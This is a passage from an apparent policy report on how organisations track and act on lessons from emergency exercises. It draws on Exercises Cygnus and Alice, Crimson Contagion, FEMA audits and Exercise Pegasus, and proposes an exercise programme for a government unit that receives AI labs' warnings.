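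The same approach could work for a smaller legal problem. Suppose a lab's lawyer holds back a fictional warning about a pathogen during an exercise because the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 probably does not protect it. Lawyers from the lab and the agency could draft the missing clause the following week, while they still remember what they needed. Until Congress acts, the improvement plan should list the problem as open and include a temporary arrangement, such as a term in the lab's testing agreement with CAISI.

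### Actions without owners and lessons marked complete

Britain ran two exercises in 2016 whose findings were directly relevant to the Covid-19 pandemic four years later. In February, Exercise Alice examined how England would handle an outbreak of MERS, a disease caused by a coronavirus. It produced 12 actions, including a briefing paper on South Korea's recent outbreak and a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024), the health department was responsible for assigning the actions but never did.

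Officials did not complete the briefing paper or the work on quarantine. In September 2020, the department acknowledged that it might have started building testing systems earlier if it had understood the Asian responses better. Naming an owner for each action would have taken a few minutes, though it would not have guaranteed that the work got done.

In October 2016, more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day UK simulation of an influenza pandemic in its seventh week. The exercise report listed 22 detailed lessons and concluded that the country's plans and capabilities could not cope with a severe pandemic. The follow-up had owners and a work plan, and in March 2017 the government set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to deal with the findings.

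The board soon lacked people and attention. In August 2017, the director of the government's civil contingencies secretariat warned that the programme lacked resources. Ministers later delayed its completion from early 2018 to early 2019. The ministerial committee that had ordered the work last met in February 2017, and the board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019. Officials stopped work on an overall plan for running the response because they had to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal.

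By June 2020, more than three and a half years after the exercise, the government considered that it had fully addressed eight of the 22 lessons (36%) and partly addressed six. Work on the other eight continued.

Even this figure depends on what officials counted as complete. They marked lessons about triage and extra hospital capacity as complete because the health service had written two internal briefing papers, although in November 2019 it was still writing the guidance that hospitals would use. Another completed lesson was to hold regular meetings of the four nations' health ministers and chief medical officers. According to the notes, such meetings were part of the plans for a future pandemic and were already taking place because of Covid-19.

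The count may also understate progress in places. Officials listed the lesson on antiviral drugs as ongoing because they continually review those plans, so a well-run stockpile might never count as complete. A tracker is more informative if it records separately whether someone has made the change and whether a test has shown that it works. In the port example, "playbook updated" would be a change, and "night shift reached Norland in 12 minutes" would be a test result.

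Completing all 22 lessons would still have left large gaps, because none of the British exercises before Covid-19 rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing or lockdowns. Officials could therefore learn little from the exercise reports about how these measures work in practice. A perfect completion rate shows only that an organisation has dealt with the problems its exercises raised.

Some findings also went unaddressed for years. The Herald reported that Exercise Winter Willow in 2007 had called for better coordination between organisations' business continuity plans. When the National Audit Office reviewed a set of plans for its 2021 report, it still found no sign of this coordination in most of them.

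### Crimson Contagion and the time available

The Crimson Contagion exercise, held from 13 to 16 August 2019, involved 19 US federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 87 hospitals and many other organisations. They responded to a fictional bird flu virus that spread between people around the world. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran the exercise and led the simulated federal response.

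HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) found several problems with information sharing. States did not know which channels to use to request information from federal agencies or report to them. HHS and FEMA kept records on different systems, and both sent senior-leader briefings to the White House's National Security Council, which caused confusion about which was the official source. Federal agencies also gave states no standard template for reporting on all essential services. Liaison staff in the two departments' operations centres worked well, and HHS considered their role critical.

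During play, only three of the 12 states indicated that they were unclear about how the government would distribute vaccine and stockpiled supplies. At the meeting held to agree on the report, nearly all 12 confirmed the problem. Evaluators who had counted only the complaints made during play would have thought it was rare.

HHS had a draft report in October 2019, and Robert Kadlec, the assistant secretary who directed the exercise, signed the covering letter on 9 December. The final version is dated January 2020, when Covid-19 was already spreading. In March, HuffPost cited a New York Times report that the Trump administration had done little to act on many of the lessons.

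The criticism is fairer for some findings than for others. HHS estimated that it would need more than $10 billion in new funding as soon as such a virus appeared, which only Congress could provide. The United States also lacked the factories and raw materials to make enough masks, and no government could have fixed this in the five months after the exercise. But the White House could have decided in an afternoon which department would brief it, and HHS could have written the missing template within weeks. In his letter, Kadlec asked the recipients to work through the findings together and write the solutions into their plans, but he assigned no owners and set no deadlines.

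Organisations should therefore make the easy fixes before the report is ready. Norland can publish a phone number the morning after the hotwash, even if the evaluators need another two months to explain the other 53 hours.

### Keeping track across many organisations

The U.S. Code's *Remedial action management program* requires FEMA to track remedial actions from exercises and analyse long-term trends, but for more than a decade auditors have reported problems with tracking.

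After the TOPOFF 4 counter-terrorism exercise, the DHS inspector general asked FEMA to develop regulations on reporting the progress of corrective actions, but accepted FEMA's preference to work out a mechanism with the White House instead (DHS OIG, *FEMA's Implementation of Recommendations from Top Officials 4*, 2010). Two years later, the inspector general found that FEMA had no clear guidance for tracking or prioritizing its own corrective actions. Fewer than 40% of the corrective actions from national exercises were complete, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *FEMA National Level Exercises Lessons Not Realized* (2012).

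In 2014, GAO found that each department was responsible for its own corrective actions, but neither FEMA nor its parent department collected full information on their progress. GAO listed some actions from the 2010 and 2011 national exercises as still open in November 2014. In 2018, FEMA set up procedures for a working group, whose members typically reported on their actions every month. By May of that year, the group had tracked 19 actions, mostly from real disasters, and GAO closed its recommendation.

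In May 2020, however, GAO reported that FEMA lacked a formal mechanism for tracking corrective actions and had completed after-action reviews for only 29% of the disasters from 2017 to 2019. The 2014 and 2020 findings do not strictly contradict each other, because the 2014 audit covered actions across several departments, while the 2020 audit concentrated on FEMA's reviews of disasters. They still suggest that an auditor can close a recommendation before the new system has become routine.

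Congressional Research Service's *National Level Exercises* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security has since responded to the 2020 audit with two new programmes for managing after-action reports. Legis1's 2026 statement that the government has no formal tracking system therefore seems to describe the situation before those programmes. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the programmes work, because reports on the results of national exercises are not public. The current exercise, which runs from April 2026 into 2027, includes a test of information sharing during cyberattacks, so its results would be useful to labs and the agencies they deal with.

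Keeping findings in separate lists also makes shared causes harder to see. GAO's *Biodefense* (2021) identified 74 exercises on biological threats that US agencies held jointly between 2009 and 2019. Its auditors counted over 500 findings in 19 reports on exercises and real outbreaks, but the agencies did not routinely work together to look for patterns and root causes.

Something similar could happen with far fewer organisations. Suppose each of the five labs with CAISI agreements holds its own exercise and finds that its night staff cannot reach the same agency. Each assumes its contact list is out of date and corrects it. Someone who saw all five reports would realise the agency has no night desk. CAISI or the Frontier Model Forum could keep a joint list of causes, with the labs' names removed, and look for repeats twice a year.

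### The dispute over publication

The strongest British evidence for sharing exercise reports comes from organisations that were not given them. The Local Government Association, which represents councils in England, obtained the Cygnus report only after another body took legal action in 2020, and first heard of Exercise Alice in 2022. Its chief executive told the Covid-19 Inquiry that knowing about issues such as quarantine would have changed councils' planning. Care home providers and the Royal College of Nursing also could not learn from the Cygnus report.

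Publication can also put pressure on ministers and executives, because a minister who can read a list of unfinished actions in a newspaper has a reason to ask about them. The governments did not publish the Cygnus and Crimson Contagion reports promptly, and nobody knows how much difference it would have made if they had. Publication does not guarantee action, since CISA publishes its Cyber Storm reports and many of the latest recommendations still have no specific agency responsible for them.

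One argument for keeping findings secret is that people will be more candid. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science and medicine, list concerns about liability and political consequences among the barriers to insightful after-action reports. If a lab is under investigation and its lawyers expect every finding to become public, they may remove the most useful ones from the draft or advise the lab not to take part.

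The other reason is security. An attacker who reads that nobody answers at Norland's desk at night can attack then, whereas a virus can't exploit a published weakness. The lessons of pandemic exercises therefore apply only partly to a channel for warnings about cyberattacks.

Officials can also restrict a report far more than necessary. HHS told recipients of the Crimson Contagion report to share it only with people who needed to know and to lock it away when unattended. When someone requested it under the Freedom of Information Act in 2020, the department released all 73 pages unredacted. Findings about confusing conference calls and missing templates would have been of little use to an enemy even in 2019. The release itself does not prove that secrecy was pointless then, because the pandemic had since exposed many of the same weaknesses.

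Organisations can report shared findings separately from findings about a single organisation. In one exercise described in the Nevada National Security Sites' *Exercise Updates*, the joint report included only findings relevant to several agencies. Findings about a single agency went into that agency's internal report. A lab might accept this arrangement more readily than full publication, but outsiders would not learn whether the lab had fixed its own faults.

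A public summary with a confidential annex would allow more scrutiny. For the nine lost hours, the two parts might look like this:

| Public summary | Confidential annex |
|---|---|
| A participant took more than eight hours to find the right contact in another country | Alder's name, and the log of calls and emails to the wrong offices |
| Two organisations have to act by 7 February | The owners' names and the desk's direct number |
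| A retest in June succeeded | How the night shift reached the desk, and what still went wrong |

If a finding would help an attacker, the organisers could withhold it until the fault is fixed, but for no more than perhaps six months, so that nobody can keep it secret by leaving the fault in place. An auditor or a legislative committee should be able to read the annex in confidence and check that the summary is honest. Other organisations that depend on the channel should receive the relevant parts of the annex, even if they did not take part in the exercise.

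The Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that the governments of the UK publish a report within three months of each civil emergency exercise, unless national security prevents it (reproduced in the Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry*, 2026). It also called for an action plan within six months and a single online archive for all the documents, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*.

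Exercise Pegasus is the first big test of this approach. On three days in September and October 2025 (dates from Parallel Parliament, 2025), thousands of people across the UK responded to an invented enterovirus from a fictional island, from its emergence through containment and mitigation. The organisers had first held a tabletop exercise, Exercise Solaris, with 17 of the partnerships that coordinate local emergency services, compared with eight in Cygnus. Participants in Solaris complained of inconsistent guidance, and the organisers planned to use their feedback to design the Pegasus scenario, according to The MJ's *Pandemic pandemonium*.

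The UK Government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* uses early findings from the exercise and promises the full report for winter 2026. Three months after the last exercise day would have been the end of January 2026. The government can argue that the exercise had not finished, because it had planned a further phase on recovery for summer 2026 (Westminster Brief's *Exercise Pegasus 2025*). But councils would then wait more than a year for the full findings on containment. Publishing a short report after each phase would avoid this delay, and a lab or agency that plans several exercises in a year could do the same.

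### A programme for the first year

A new organisation, such as a government unit that expects to receive labs' warnings, could hold four kinds of exercise in its first year. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Month | Exercise | People and time | Staff hours | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 | One unannounced call a month | Two people, half an hour each time | 12 | Someone corrects the roster within a week of any failure |
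| 3 | Tabletop exercise | 12 people, four hours | 48 | An improvement plan within two weeks, then four months for repairs |
| 7 | Functional exercise | 25 people, eight hours | 200 | A report within six weeks, though easy repairs start the next day |
| 11 | Retest of the worst failure | Ten people, four hours | 40 | A public summary that shows which actions have passed a test |

The total is 300 staff hours, and preparation will probably take longer than that. The timetable is realistic for a small organisation, since HHS went from its first Crimson Contagion tabletop to the functional exercise in under seven months. The first call should come before the tabletop invitations go out.

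The months between exercises are for fixing the problems found in the last one. An organisation that has not finished its main fixes by month 7 should postpone the functional exercise by a few weeks or leave the unfixed step out of it.

Organisers should retest the failure that would have mattered most in a real crisis, which may not be the one that took longest. They should use a different shift and a new scenario, and the control group should give no more help than before. If the warning fails at the same point again, the evaluators probably misjudged the cause and should reassess it, then revise the improvement plan.

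Within 30 days of a real incident, the organisation should reconstruct who knew what and when, as it would after an exercise. If a previously repaired step worked, the incident counts as its retest. If something new failed, the organisation should repair that step and test it in a short extra exercise within three months of the repair.

The other trigger is a change of leadership, either at the top of the agency or in a post such as the lab's head of security. Matt Hancock, who became Britain's health secretary in July 2018, told the Inquiry that he had found the existence of the Pandemic Flu Readiness Board reassuring. But four months after he took office, the board stopped meeting for a year. A new leader would learn more from listening to an unannounced test call in the first week than from a briefing on the organisation's structure. They should also take part in a two-hour tabletop exercise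 within 60 days.

Large staff changes below the top level deserve the same response, because relying on people's memories works only while those people stay. The Cygnus report found that participants relied on what people remembered of the 2009 swine flu pandemic and neglected the written plans.

A real emergency may interrupt the programme. FEMA cancelled most of its 2020 national exercise, which was about cybersecurity, because of the demands of Covid-19. Postponing a large exercise is sensible then, but a senior person should have to set the new date at the same time. The monthly calls can continue throughout, since each takes two people half an hour.
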